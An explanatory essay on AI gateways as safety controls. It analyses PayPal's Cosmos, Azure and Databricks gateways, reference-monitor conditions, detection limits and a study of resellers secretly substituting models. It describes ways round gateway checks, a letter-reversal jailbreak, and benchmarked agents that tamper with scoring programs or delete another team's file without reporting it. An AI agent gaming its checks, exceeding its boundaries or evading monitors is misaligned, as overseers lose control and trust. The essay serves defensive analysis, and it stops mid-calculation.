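# Can a governance layer across several AI providers be a reliable safety control?

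## What a governance layer does and what reliability requires of it

A governance layer is software that sits between an organisation's applications and the AI models they use. Many organisations rent their models from providers, the companies that run them. An application sends a text, the prompt, to a provider over a network and receives another text, the output. An organisation with several providers and a few hundred applications soon has hundreds of separate connections, each with its own password, log and rules. A governance layer replaces these with one point that all requests pass through, where it blocks or changes some, forwards the rest and keeps records. Vendors sell such software as an "AI gateway" or "LLM gateway" (LLM stands for large language model), and some large firms write their own, as the payments company PayPal did with Cosmos.

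The rules in these products mostly concern who may use which model, how much a department may spend and which data may leave the company. A safety control has the harder job of stopping harmful uses of a model, or harmful behaviour by one, and whoever relies on it needs to know how often it will fail. The layer has no access to any model's internal workings. It works from prompts, outputs and metadata such as model names, caller identifiers, labels and counts of tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text.

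### One request, there and back

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks an internal application to summarise a letter. The steps below follow the order in Cosmos, the gateway that Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*. Other gateways differ in detail.

The application, or caller, sends a message containing the name of the model requested, standing instructions, the letter, and definitions of any tools the model may use. It attaches a credential, a secret string that the insurer's own systems issued. The layer checks the credential, reads the model name from the message, looks the model up in its catalogue and checks whether the caller may use it. Then it fetches a second credential, which the provider accepts, and checks the caller's rate and spending limits. It translates the message into the provider's format and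 sends it to an endpoint, the network address where the provider offers the model.

The provider runs a model and returns the summary along with metadata. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes a sample exchange for developers in which the metadata includes a message identifier, a model name, the reason the text stopped, and counts of input and output tokens. The layer translates the reply back, multiplies the token counts by the prices in its catalogue, charges the cost to the caller's budget, and writes a log entry.

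| What the layer sees | Who writes it | What the layer can confirm for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's credential | The organisation's identity system; the caller presents it | That it is valid, and to which person or application it belongs |
| Name of the model requested | The caller | What the caller asked for |
| Instructions, prompt, tool definitions | The caller, often pasting in other people's text | The exact words, but not whether they are true |
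| End-user identifier, workflow tags | The calling application | That the application sent them |
| Time, endpoint and provider credential used | The layer | All of it |
| Output and any tool calls | Whatever answers at the endpoint | The exact words, but not which model produced them |
| Name of the answering model | The provider | That the provider sent it |
| Reason for stopping, category of any refusal | The provider | That the provider sent it |
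| Token counts | The provider | A rough count of the visible text |
| Cost | The layer, from its own prices and the provider's token counts | The arithmetic |

The distinction in the last column between established and reported facts is important. Established facts concern things the layer did or checked itself, such as which provider credential it used. Reported facts, such as which model produced the summary, come only from another party. They are probably true most of the time, since providers have contracts to keep and most callers have no reason to lie. But a false report looks the same in the log as a true one.

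Established facts may also prove less than they seem to. A valid credential shows only that someone holds it, and the holder may have stolen it. In Cosmos, a personal token identifies one employee, but a business application's credential identifies only the application. If the insurer's gateway works the same way, it can identify the claims handler only by a name that the application supplies, if it supplies one.

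Log files record both kinds of fact together. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard, lists the fields that software should record for each model call. The provider field reflects the recording software's "best knowledge" and may differ from the actual provider, because many hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to models from other companies. The field for the answering model must contain the exact name of the model used, which a gateway can generally get only from the reply.

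The model named in a reply can differ from the one requested for legitimate reasons. Anthropic, for example, offers a fallback service that reruns a declined request on another model within the same call, and the reply names the model that answered. Anthropic's safety classifiers sort refusals into categories such as biology and cyber, but a reply from a fallback model omits the category under which the first model declined, according to the documentation for testing software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The governance layer can therefore detect that a different model answered, but not that the provider had classed the request as a biological risk.

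Providers have the same difficulty in the other direction, because thousands of employees behind one gateway can look like a single customer, distinguished only by identifiers that the customer chooses. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests by risk and may block a single end user, but only if the application sends an identifier, which OpenAI recommends but does not require. Without one, OpenAI can only act against the whole organisation. Anthropic's *Crear un mensaje*, the Spanish edition of its developer reference, lists a similar optional field, which Anthropic may use to help detect abuse.

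Reported facts can still be useful. Under a sensible rule from Sasidharan and colleagues, tags that a calling platform attaches may label a request in the records but never expand what the request is allowed to do.

### The case for one layer and the end-to-end argument

Engineers have good reasons to build these layers. Sasidharan and colleagues write that when every application connects directly to every provider, provider keys multiply until nobody can revoke them centrally. Code written for one provider's format cannot use another provider's model, spending has no organisation-wide budget, and each team logs and protects data in its own way. A layer in between gives the company one policy and one log, and lets it change the provider behind a model without changing the applications.

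*AI Governance* (2026), from the gateway vendor Traefik, adds a security argument for gateways. If an application enforces its own spending limits and writes its own log, an attacker who takes over the application also controls the limits and the log. If a gateway outside the application handles them, the attacker has to compromise the gateway as well. Traefik also separates governance, meaning access, quotas and logs, from AI safety, meaning the prevention of harmful outputs, and assigns safety to other tools. But the same page lists content filtering among a gateway's duties, so a buyer could easily mistake governance for safety.

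The classic reason for doubting central functions comes from computer networking. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued that a network cannot completely perform some functions, such as error checking, because only the applications at its two ends have the necessary knowledge.

Their main example is a file that has to travel from computer A to computer B undamaged. The disk at A may misread it, software on either machine may miscopy it, the network may drop or alter part of it, and either machine may crash halfway. A perfect network would prevent only the network errors, so the application still has to make its own check. B reads the finished copy back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short number that changes if the file does) and sends it to A for comparison. Once that check exists, a more reliable network only reduces how often A must resend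 the file.

Saltzer and colleagues also describe what happened at M.I.T. when people left the check out. Several local networks there used checksums on every link between gateways, the computers that joined one network to the next. Programmers knew this and assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed. It corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings. Saltzer and colleagues accept that an incomplete function in the middle can be worth having for performance, but people at M.I.T. mistook it for a complete one.

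For an AI request, the ends are the model on one side and the person or program that will use the answer on the other. The provider's end knows which model produced an answer. Whether instructions for growing a bacterium will serve a vaccine or a weapon depends on the user's end. The layer in the middle knows neither directly. However, it holds the provider credentials and decides who may benefit from them, so it is itself an end point for that function. Saltzer and colleagues asked for this care in identifying the ends, and called their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule.

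They also conceded that, although applications should encrypt their own data, a network that encrypts everything automatically can serve the separate purpose of stopping a misbehaving user or program from deliberately sending out what should stay inside. Leaving that job to the end points would make no sense, because one of them is the threat. Clark returned to the subject in 2000, as Rickard recounts in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, and recognised that many internet users did not have other people's interests at heart. Traefik's point about the hijacked application follows the same logic.

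The two positions agree that access rules and budgets belong in the middle, and that the middle shouldn't be expected to verify an answer's correctness. Detecting harmful use is harder to place, because the ends hold the knowledge it requires and one of them may be hostile.

### Three conditions from 1972

Computer security has an older set of requirements for a checkpoint that must hold against hostile users. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three conditions:

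- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- The system always invokes it, with no exempt group of programs.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works.

Anderson showed how a real system failed these requirements. On a Honeywell computer of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The system therefore did not always invoke the monitor. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

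Governance layers have similar problems. An application that keeps its own provider key bypasses the layer, as does an employee who opens a chatbot in a browser. Tampering is also a practical danger, as the compromises of the open-source gateway LiteLLM showed. Only some parts of a typical product meet the condition about size. Engineers can fully test a rule that compares a credential with a list, but not a content filter that is a language model, because the filter accepts any text.

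*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies the 1972 conditions to AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions through tools. It supports the basic idea of a separate layer. If developers write a safety rule into the prompt, the data it is meant to control can override it, because the model reads both together. The check therefore has to sit outside the model. That is not sufficient, because the check must also cover every path, and a model used as the monitor still reads text that the agent controls.

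The reference monitor's three conditions also assume that every user is positively identified at all times, which Anderson left to other security measures. A gateway that identifies the claims application but not the claims handler using it does not meet this assumption.

### A fourth condition: enough to go on

Anderson's monitor had to decide whether a particular user could read a particular file, and a table of users and files contained everything it needed to decide correctly. A safety control at a gateway lacks this advantage because no such table exists for harm. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on enforcing security for AI agents, explains that whether an agent's action is authorised often depends on where data came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on intent, which it cannot specify in advance. A monitor that can only answer yes or no must then err towards refusing legitimate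 work or towards letting attacks through.

A reliable safety control therefore needs a fourth condition: what it observes must be enough to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This condition has a precise form. Let P be the probability distribution of everything the layer observes about a request, text and metadata together, when the request is harmful, and let Q be the distribution when it is harmless. A rule amounts to a set A of observations that the layer flags. Its detection rate, the share of harmful requests it flags, is P(A). (Statisticians call this the rule's power.) Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

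TV(P, Q) = largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A

Since the rule's own set A is one of those sets, it follows at once that

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

A rule that decides partly by chance is an average of fixed rules, so the bound covers it as well.

The distance is based on the feature, or combination of features, that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It is the share of harmful requests that have it minus the share of harmless requests that do. The distance is 0 when the two groups look exactly alike and 1 when they never look alike. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether to draw a harmful or a harmless request, and an observer gets only the information available to the layer. At a distance of 0.6, the best possible observer guesses which kind was drawn correctly 80% of the time.

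Because harmful requests are rare, most flagged requests can be harmless even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a gateway receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, with a distance of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures are illustrative, and the volume is modest compared with that of Cosmos, which handles millions of requests a day. The detection rate can be at most 61%, so the layer catches at most 61 harmful requests a day and lets at least 39 through. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, producing 9,999 false alarms. At best, about one flagged request in 165 is harmful. Reviewing the day's flags at two minutes each would take around 335 hours.

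The 61% is only an upper limit. Suppose the groups differ in only one feature, which appears in 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. The distance is again 0.6, but a rule that flags every request with the feature raises almost 200,000 false alarms a day. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, the layer can flag only one in twenty requests with the feature, so it catches just 4 of the 100 harmful ones.

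A better classifier can bring a layer closer to its ceiling but cannot raise the ceiling, because a score computed from the observations adds no information to them. To raise the ceiling, the layer must observe more, such as a month of one caller's requests instead of a single request. The same bound then applies to months of traffic, where the distance may be larger.

Requiring callers to label each request's risk would not help the layer if they labeled every request, harmful or harmless, "low risk". The layer could then pick out only the sets of requests it could already pick out by text alone, so the largest gap would still be 0.6 and the ceiling would still be 61 requests a day.

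The result holds even if harmless requests carry different labels. For example, harmless requests about chemistry might be labeled "medium risk" a third of the time. A dishonest caller who knows this can use the same mix of labels. If the label has the same probabilities in both groups, given the rest of the observation, those probabilities multiply P and Q by the same factors, and summing the differences over all possible labels gives the same distance as before.

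Honest labels help against careless users and innocent mistakes, but not against callers who lie. If 50 of the 100 harmful requests came from callers who truthfully wrote "high risk", the layer could stop all 50 without adding any false alarms. If the text of the other 50 were as hard to judge as before, the layer could catch at most 61% of them, and the ceiling on the share of all harmful requests caught would rise from 61% to about 80%.

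A field can add to the distance between harmful and harmless requests even when people lie, provided they cannot copy the value a harmless request would have. Credentials work this way against outsiders, who cannot present a valid one unless they steal it or someone gives it to them. They do much less against insiders, because an employee who misuses a model from their own account presents a valid credential.

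## PayPal's gateway: what a well-built layer controls

Cosmos, PayPal's gateway, shows how much a governance layer can do when a large company builds one carefully. Sasidharan and colleagues, who work at PayPal, report that more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses depended on it in September 2026. It handled about 200 billion tokens a day and gave access to more than 100 models from several providers. PayPal's engineers had first tried an existing product that could route requests but could not, at the time, handle live voice traffic, tie permissions to people's identities or enforce budgets for people and departments.

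A single checkpoint for this much traffic has to be fast. In PayPal's benchmark, Cosmos added a median delay of 4 milliseconds, and the delay was about 11 milliseconds or less for 99% of requests. The test ran at up to 2,262 requests a second against a simulated provider that always took 110 milliseconds to respond, and no request failed.

The benchmark has limits, most of which Sasidharan and colleagues point out. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could check it against a copy in memory. The benchmark covered only the core steps of checking the credential, finding the model, fetching the provider's credential and rewriting the request, and left out the processing of replies. It therefore doesn't measure the delay from scanning prompts for sensitive data, which is the closest thing Cosmos has to a safety filter. Content checks can be slower. According to Microsoft's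 *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway*, safety evaluation at its gateway may affect response times.

### From credential to usage record

A request to Cosmos takes the same path as the claims handler's. The gateway checks the caller, the model, the permission and the limits, forwards the request with a provider credential, and records the cost. The permission rules name managers instead of teams, so a model can be open only to people who report, directly or indirectly, to a particular executive. When a reorganisation changes who reports to that executive, access changes too.

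A caller who asks for a forbidden model gets the same "not found" reply as one who asks for a model that does not exist, so nobody can discover an unreleased model by guessing its name. PayPal logs the real reason for each refusal.

The credential that Cosmos attaches may belong to the user, the application or the gateway itself, depending on the provider, but the caller never sees it. This practice, called credential brokering, is the strongest control in the design because it does not depend on callers behaving well. Callers have no key to PayPal's account with a provider, so they cannot use it without going through the gateway. If an application's settings leak, the thief gets a credential that works only at the gateway and under its rules. Brokering does not stop employees from using their own accounts with a provider, since those requests never reach the gateway.

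The spending rules are exact enough to write as a formula. Cosmos keeps a running total for each person and each model, and for any rule it calculates

utilisation = (the person's spending this period on the models the rule covers) ÷ (the limit)

Once utilisation (spending divided by the limit) reaches 1, the gateway blocks requests for the models that the limit covers. Suppose a family of expensive models has a limit of $200 a month, and a developer has spent $150 on one model and $60 on another. Utilisation is 1.05, so the developer can't use that family until next month but can still use cheaper models. A rule that an administrator creates on the 20th also counts spending since the 1st, because the spending totals already exist.

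PayPal has also made the rules easy to test. The gateway gathers facts such as who is calling, which model they want and what they have spent, and passes them to a separate policy engine that only returns a decision. Engineers can run that engine on invented cases without touching live traffic. When PayPal replaced an older engine, it ran both side by side and used an automated test suite to check that their decisions matched. This brings only the decision step closer to meeting Anderson's condition that a monitor be small enough to test completely. The gateway, its administration system and its identity services contain about 52,000 lines of code and run on Envoy, a large open-source program for directing network traffic.

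An early version of the gateway kept usage records in a queue in memory and lost some without anyone noticing, for instance when the queue filled up or a caller disconnected early. Now Envoy writes an entry for every request, including those that Cosmos refuses and those that break off halfway. If Envoy crashes, PayPal loses at most a few seconds of entries. The gateway also generates each record's ID, so a caller cannot reuse an old one to make a new request look like a duplicate.

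### What happens when a part breaks

PayPal's engineers had to decide, for each component, what happens to a request when that component stops working. A component fails closed if the system then refuses the request, and fails open if the system lets the request through.

In Cosmos, access control and data protection fail closed. The gateway rejects a request if the control service is down or the access rules produce an error, and it does not send a prompt outside the company if a scan for sensitive data cannot finish. Monitoring fails open, so a broken statistics service does not block requests. Spending rules fail open at first, because PayPal runs each new rule in "shadow mode", where the gateway calculates what it would have blocked but blocks nothing, and an error only produces a log entry. Once PayPal enforces the rule, the gateway rejects the request if an error occurs.

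These are sensible choices for a safety control, because an attacker gains nothing by crashing a check that fails closed. But an outage of the control service then stops AI work across the company. PayPal reports 99.999% availability by its own measure, which would be about five minutes of downtime a year.

Two weaknesses remain. First, if a rule update fails to load, the gateway keeps enforcing the last version that worked, so a person whose access an administrator has just withdrawn may still have it. Administrators can at least see the problem, because the system shows both the version they saved and the version being enforced. Second, failing closed helps only when a check breaks. If a scan runs normally but misses a card number, the gateway still sends the prompt.

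### Why tags carry no authority

Many requests reach Cosmos from internal platforms, such as tools that run AI agents for employees. PayPal establishes which employee a platform is acting for, rather than relying on the platform to report it. The employee signs in to the platform through the company's single sign-on system, which issues a signed proof of identity. The platform passes this proof to a PayPal service, which verifies it and issues a short-lived token naming the employee and the platform. The platform cannot choose whose name goes into the token. An insurer with a similar service could identify the claims handler behind a request, as well as the claims application.

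The platform may add tags to the token, such as the name of a workflow or run. PayPal cannot verify these tags in the same way, so its rule is that they may label a request but never widen its permissions ("attribution, never authority"). Each platform has a list of permitted tags, and the service rejects any others.

This is a good rule because people have little reason to lie when a tag unlocks nothing. If the tag "security testing" unlocked a model with fewer restrictions, anyone who wanted that model would have a reason to use the tag, and PayPal would soon be unable to tell from it who was testing security. A false tag can still mislead someone who reads the records later, but the record also contains the names of the employee and the platform, which the sign-on system has confirmed, and the cost still counts against the employee's own budget.

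The rule also has a drawback, because a real security team gains nothing by describing its work truthfully. If the team needs a restricted model, an administrator has to put its members on a named list, which in Cosmos can have its own spending limits and expiry date. This takes more effort than reading a tag, but it means someone other than the caller decides who gets access.

### What the default design leaves out

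Cosmos reads prompts much more closely than outputs. The control service receives the whole request because it needs the model name inside it, but by default it skips the text of the reply and collects only the token counts at the end. PayPal chose this for speed, since a reply can arrive in thousands of pieces and sending each one to a separate service for approval would slow it down. The component that translates the reply handles every piece, but it only converts formats and counts tokens, so nothing in the default design would stop a reply that contained instructions for a weapon.

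It would also be hard to find them afterwards. The usage record lists the caller, the model, the token counts, the cost and the outcome, but not the prompt or the output. A separate service compiles statistics from a copy of the text and does not keep it. An investigator could look for odd patterns in a month of one caller's metadata, but could not read what the caller had asked from these records. Cosmos also records which tools a model used. This could be useful for safety, though PayPal uses it to tell developers which unused tools they could remove to save tokens.

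The manager-based restrictions and per-person budgets apply only to requests made on behalf of an employee. Business applications follow the terms of their own registration. This is reasonable for cost control, but when a customer misuses a PayPal application, the gateway records only which application made the request. Voice support, which handles more than 2,000 calls at a time, uses a separate path that forwards audio as it arrives. Sasidharan and colleagues describe how PayPal logs these calls and keeps them connected during software updates, but they do not describe any check on what people or models say.

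The main check on content is data-loss prevention, which looks for personal and payment data in prompts before they leave the company. PayPal applies it to uses whose data require it. Fixed patterns catch items such as numbers in a known format. PayPal also hosts a detection model that uses the context, since the same number can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another. Depending on the use, the gateway then blocks the request, masks the sensitive parts or replaces them with realistic substitutes. When it uses substitutes, it puts the original values back in the reply. Substitutes avoid some of the problems that masking causes. For example, a model cannot apply a rule about age if the date of birth is masked.

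Sasidharan and colleagues say that detection is probabilistic and its accuracy varies with the type of data, so it reduces the exposure of sensitive values but isn't guaranteed to prevent it. They report no detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the reduction is. The system also depends on people classifying each use correctly. If staff register an application as free of customer data and it later starts handling some, the gateway may not check for it.

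Applications turn on the scan through their configuration and a flag on each request. The paper doesn't cover what happens when an application omits the flag. If omitting it skips the scan, applications can decide whether the protection applies to them, a kind of control that PayPal doesn't allow through tags.

Even perfect detection of sensitive data would not check for harmful use, because a request for help with a cyberattack may not contain a card number or any other sensitive data. Sasidharan and colleagues list "further safety and quality controls at the gateway" among the work still in progress.

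### Concentrated risk and compliance

Putting every provider's credentials behind one system creates a valuable target. Sasidharan and colleagues list this first among the limitations of Cosmos. They say the gateway's own access rules, secrets handling and change control must meet the standard required for the most sensitive work that passes through it.

PayPal has some protection against misuse by its own administrators. Heads of business units can change their own people's spending limits only within bounds set by the platform's administrators, nobody can approve their own request, and the system permanently records every change. But Sasidharan and colleagues describe an approval process only for requests from business units. For changes by platform administrators, who can alter the rules for the whole company, they describe only automatic checks and an audit record. A dishonest platform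 administrator, or someone using a stolen administrator's login, might therefore be able to loosen a rule without anyone else's approval.

According to the paper, the gateway provides technical controls that can contribute to compliance, but "does not by itself establish compliance with any regulatory framework". The paper also does not claim that the gateway prevents harmful use of models. The evaluation covers speed, availability and software testing, and the paper reports no trial in which someone tried to get a forbidden request through.

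### Which facts the controls rest on

Most of Cosmos's firmly enforced controls rely on facts that the gateway establishes itself or takes from PayPal's own records. Its less certain controls depend on what callers, staff or providers say, or on a judgement about text.

| Control | What it depends on | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing unknown callers | A valid credential | Established |
| Limiting a model's endpoint to certain employees | The caller's token and PayPal's staff directory | Established, if the directory is right |
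| Keeping provider keys from callers | Which credential the gateway attached | Established |
| Limiting the rate of requests | The gateway's own count | Established |
| Enforcing budgets | PayPal's prices and the provider's token counts | Partly reported |
| Sorting records by workflow | Tags from the platform | Reported |
| Choosing a data-protection policy | How staff classified the use | Reported |
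| Detecting sensitive data | The words of the prompt and a model's judgement of them | Established words, uncertain judgement |
| Ensuring that an approved model answers | The provider's word | Reported |

PayPal can enforce budgets using the token counts that providers report. Providers bill by the token, so they have no motive to report too few, which would let someone exceed a budget. If a provider reported too many, PayPal could check the counts against the visible text, at least roughly.

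The last row is harder to check. Cosmos chooses the endpoint and logs which group of servers it contacted, so PayPal can be sure where a request went. The usage record also includes a model name, but the gateway fills it in before the provider answers, so it shows only which model PayPal requested. Sasidharan and colleagues do not list a field for the model name that the provider returns with the answer, and even that name would only be the provider's claim.

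PayPal can check which model is loaded when it runs open-weight models on its own machines. Other models run elsewhere, and more companies can be involved than it seems. PayPal reaches Anthropic's Claude models through Google's cloud platform where it can, so it relies on Google to run the model that Anthropic made. There is no reason to think Google does otherwise, but a rule restricting employees to approved models in practice restricts them to approved endpoints. Testing the answers can provide some evidence about which model wrote them, but the described functions of Cosmos don't include such a test.

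### Microsoft's and Databricks' gateways

Companies that do not want to build a gateway can rent one. Microsoft made its Azure AI Gateway generally available in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026). The gateway connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and others. Its functions include budgets, token limits, content safety checks and lists of permitted tools (Baeke, *Notes of the week*, 2026). Microsoft also sells an older product, API Management, with many of the same features. Databricks, a data-management company, offers a competitor, Unity Gateway.

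Databricks and Microsoft both go further than Cosmos in handling content. Databricks' *AI governance with Unity Gateway* describes policies that can act on each request and response based on its content and the caller. Customers can write these policies themselves or use another vendor's filter, and they can store the full text of requests and responses. Microsoft's documentation for API Management describes automatic moderation of prompts and an option to log both prompts and outputs. An investigator with such logs could read what a caller asked for and received, but the logs would also be a large new store of sensitive text.

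A check supplied by a vendor can also disappear when the vendor changes the product. In October 2026, Microsoft's *Migrate from the AI Gateway SKU to AI Gateway resource type (preview)* (2026) told customers of the trial version that the new version of the gateway did not support the content safety policy. It advised them to identify the applications that depended on the policy and choose an alternative before moving. Content safety was again among the functions Baeke listed by the November release, but a customer who had moved in October without reading the notice would have lost a protection in the meantime.

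How reliably a gateway identifies callers depends on how the customer configures it. Microsoft's sample configuration for API Management counts tokens by user and takes the user's name from a field that the caller fills in. This is harmless for usage statistics, but the product also lets customers base token limits on almost any value. If a customer based a limit on that field, a caller could escape it by changing the name. Databricks, like PayPal, uses tags on requests to divide up costs. In the trial version of Azure AI Gateway that InfoQ's *Azure API Management Adds Dedicated AI Gateway Tier* (2026) described in August, one access key opened every model and tool on the gateway, so a single leaked key would have exposed them all.

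Rios (2026), in *A closer look at Microsoft Foundry AI Gateway*, tested the product in November and found a gap that matters more for safety. A client with the right permissions could still call a model directly and avoid every rule on the gateway, although Rios had understood from Microsoft's documentation that connecting the model to the gateway would block direct calls. Applications don't need a provider key, much as in Cosmos, because the gateway calls models with its own identity. Customers can close the direct route by removing those permissions from their applications, although some applications may regain access through permissions inherited from elsewhere in the system. Customers can also put the model on a private network, but they would have to restrict other access to that network too, and the gateway's support for private networking was still in preview. Azure customers who want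 to follow PayPal's practice of never giving callers a provider credential therefore have to set that up and check it themselves.

With the commercial gateways, too, the name in a request commonly differs from the model behind it. Applications on Azure request a model by alias, and an administrator can change which model the alias points to without changing the application. Databricks can split traffic between models, switch to another when one fails, or automatically choose a model for each coding task. The gateway can record these substitutions because it makes them itself, but it has no record if a company further along the route replaces the model behind an endpoint.

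## Resold model access: when the name on the endpoint is wrong

A company that sells access to an expensive model can save money by secretly running a cheaper one. Large providers have contracts and reputations that discourage this, but many resellers have neither. Some providers don't sell access in certain countries, including China, and official prices can be too high for students and individual researchers. Resellers serve these customers using their own credentials. The customer changes the network address in an application to the reseller's, keeps the model name and pays the reseller.

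*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether services that resell model access deliver the models they advertise. The researchers, most of them at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, call these services "shadow APIs" (an API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another). The term excludes official resale channels such as Microsoft's Azure, services that disclose where they send requests, and software that forwards a customer's own provider key.

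Zhang and colleagues began their search for these services with papers accepted at two 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. Among the 2,113 papers with public code, they found 92 whose code called language models through an API, including 21 whose code called at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search with each new address until no more turned up. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. The method finds services popular with researchers who publish their code, so businesses may use others.

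Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Eleven of the 17 ran on open-source software, mainly a program called OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI. These programs do much the same job as Cosmos, so a reseller can use the same kind of software as a legitimate gateway. A dishonest reseller can use the routing that companies rely on to change providers to serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

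### What the endpoints delivered

Zhang and colleagues closely examined three popular public services, which they called A, E and H. The services sold access to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The researchers tested eight models at each service, for 24 endpoints in total. Between September and December 2025, they sent the same questions to these endpoints and to the providers' own, and averaged the results of three runs.

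On science and mathematics questions, average accuracy was 2.64 percentage points below the official level at service E, 6.46 points below at H and 9.81 points below at A. Some models did far worse than these averages. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, what service A sold as Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points lower than Google's own endpoint.

The largest gap came on questions modelled on the American medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official endpoint and about 37% through each of the three services. One question described a patient in labour who is bleeding heavily and asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for the birth. The official endpoint answered correctly in every run, while all three services gave the same wrong answer in every run. Gemini also lost more than 40 points on a legal test. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini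 differed much less. On at least 92% of the medical questions, each service and the official endpoint were either both right or both wrong.

The researchers also tested safety with jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. A second model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. Under a jailbreak that disguises a request by reversing its letters, Gemini-2.5-flash's answers scored 0.90 through Google and 0.67 to 0.68 through the resellers. Under another jailbreak, GPT-5-mini's answers scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 through the official endpoint, and on a second set of requests they scored 0.05 and 0.01. These relative increases are large, but GPT-5-mini's answers were rarely harmful through either endpoint.

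A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a safer model, because a weak model may fail to decode the reversed request. A company that runs its safety tests through a reseller might approve Gemini-2.5-flash because of the lower scores, then connect to Google directly and get a model that complies more often.

To find out which models were answering, Zhang and colleagues used fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. The table shows the closest match for each endpoint.

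| Model sold | Closest match at A | Closest match at E | Closest match at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Same model | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same model |
| GPT-5-mini | Same model, poor match | Same model | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Same model |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Same model, poor match | Same model | Same model |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Same model | Same model | Same model |
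| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek model | Same model, poor match | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same model | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed because a different model matched best. Three more (12.50%) matched the right model, but much less closely than the official endpoint did.

### How far the evidence goes

Chance errors are unlikely to explain most of the failures. When Zhang and colleagues tested fingerprinting on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones about 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would fail by mistake on average.

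The identity of the substitutes is less certain, because the method can only pick from a list of 60 models. The GPT-5 endpoints at A and E matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on the mathematics competition. A model that small should have done much worse. The match is therefore evidence that those endpoints did not serve GPT-5 in its normal form, but weaker evidence that they served GLM-4-9B.

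Saving money also can't explain every substitution. Four of the eleven failed endpoints matched a larger or newer model than the one the customer paid for, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Other cases look more like overcharging. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much accuracy a customer lost, although a sample this small could miss a moderate relationship.

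Zhang and colleagues treat a difference in behaviour as showing only that an endpoint fails to reproduce the official one, whatever the cause. If the answers match a specific other model, they call this evidence consistent with substitution, which supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it. They use the term "deceptive model claim" when a service sells an endpoint under one name and its fingerprint matches another model, but they add that the term does not establish what the operator intended. A reseller might itself have been deceived. Service E, for example, buys from more than 54 suppliers, any of which could have swapped a model before E received the answer. The researchers limit their findings on behaviour and identity to A, E and H, and draw no conclusion about which models the other 14 services deliver.

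Gemini-2.5-flash had the worst collapse of any model on the medical test, but its fingerprint matched the right model at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the real model with its "thinking" (the reasoning it writes before answering) switched off or cut short to save money. If so, customers got a much worse product under the correct name, and even a governance layer that could confirm the model's identity would not have caught the problem.

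### Why a wrong name is a safety problem

Organisations approve models for particular uses partly because of how those models behave in tests, and behaviour varies widely between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

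OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of test runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to measure cheating, so an insurer shouldn't expect the same rates in its daily work, but a gap this wide would probably still matter there.

A rule that approves a model by name approves whatever answers under that name. Suppose an insurer allows agents to handle claims only with GPT-6.2 Astra, and a reseller sends one request in ten to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead. On Gray Swan's test, the overall cheating rate would be

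0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 62.8% = 7.0%,

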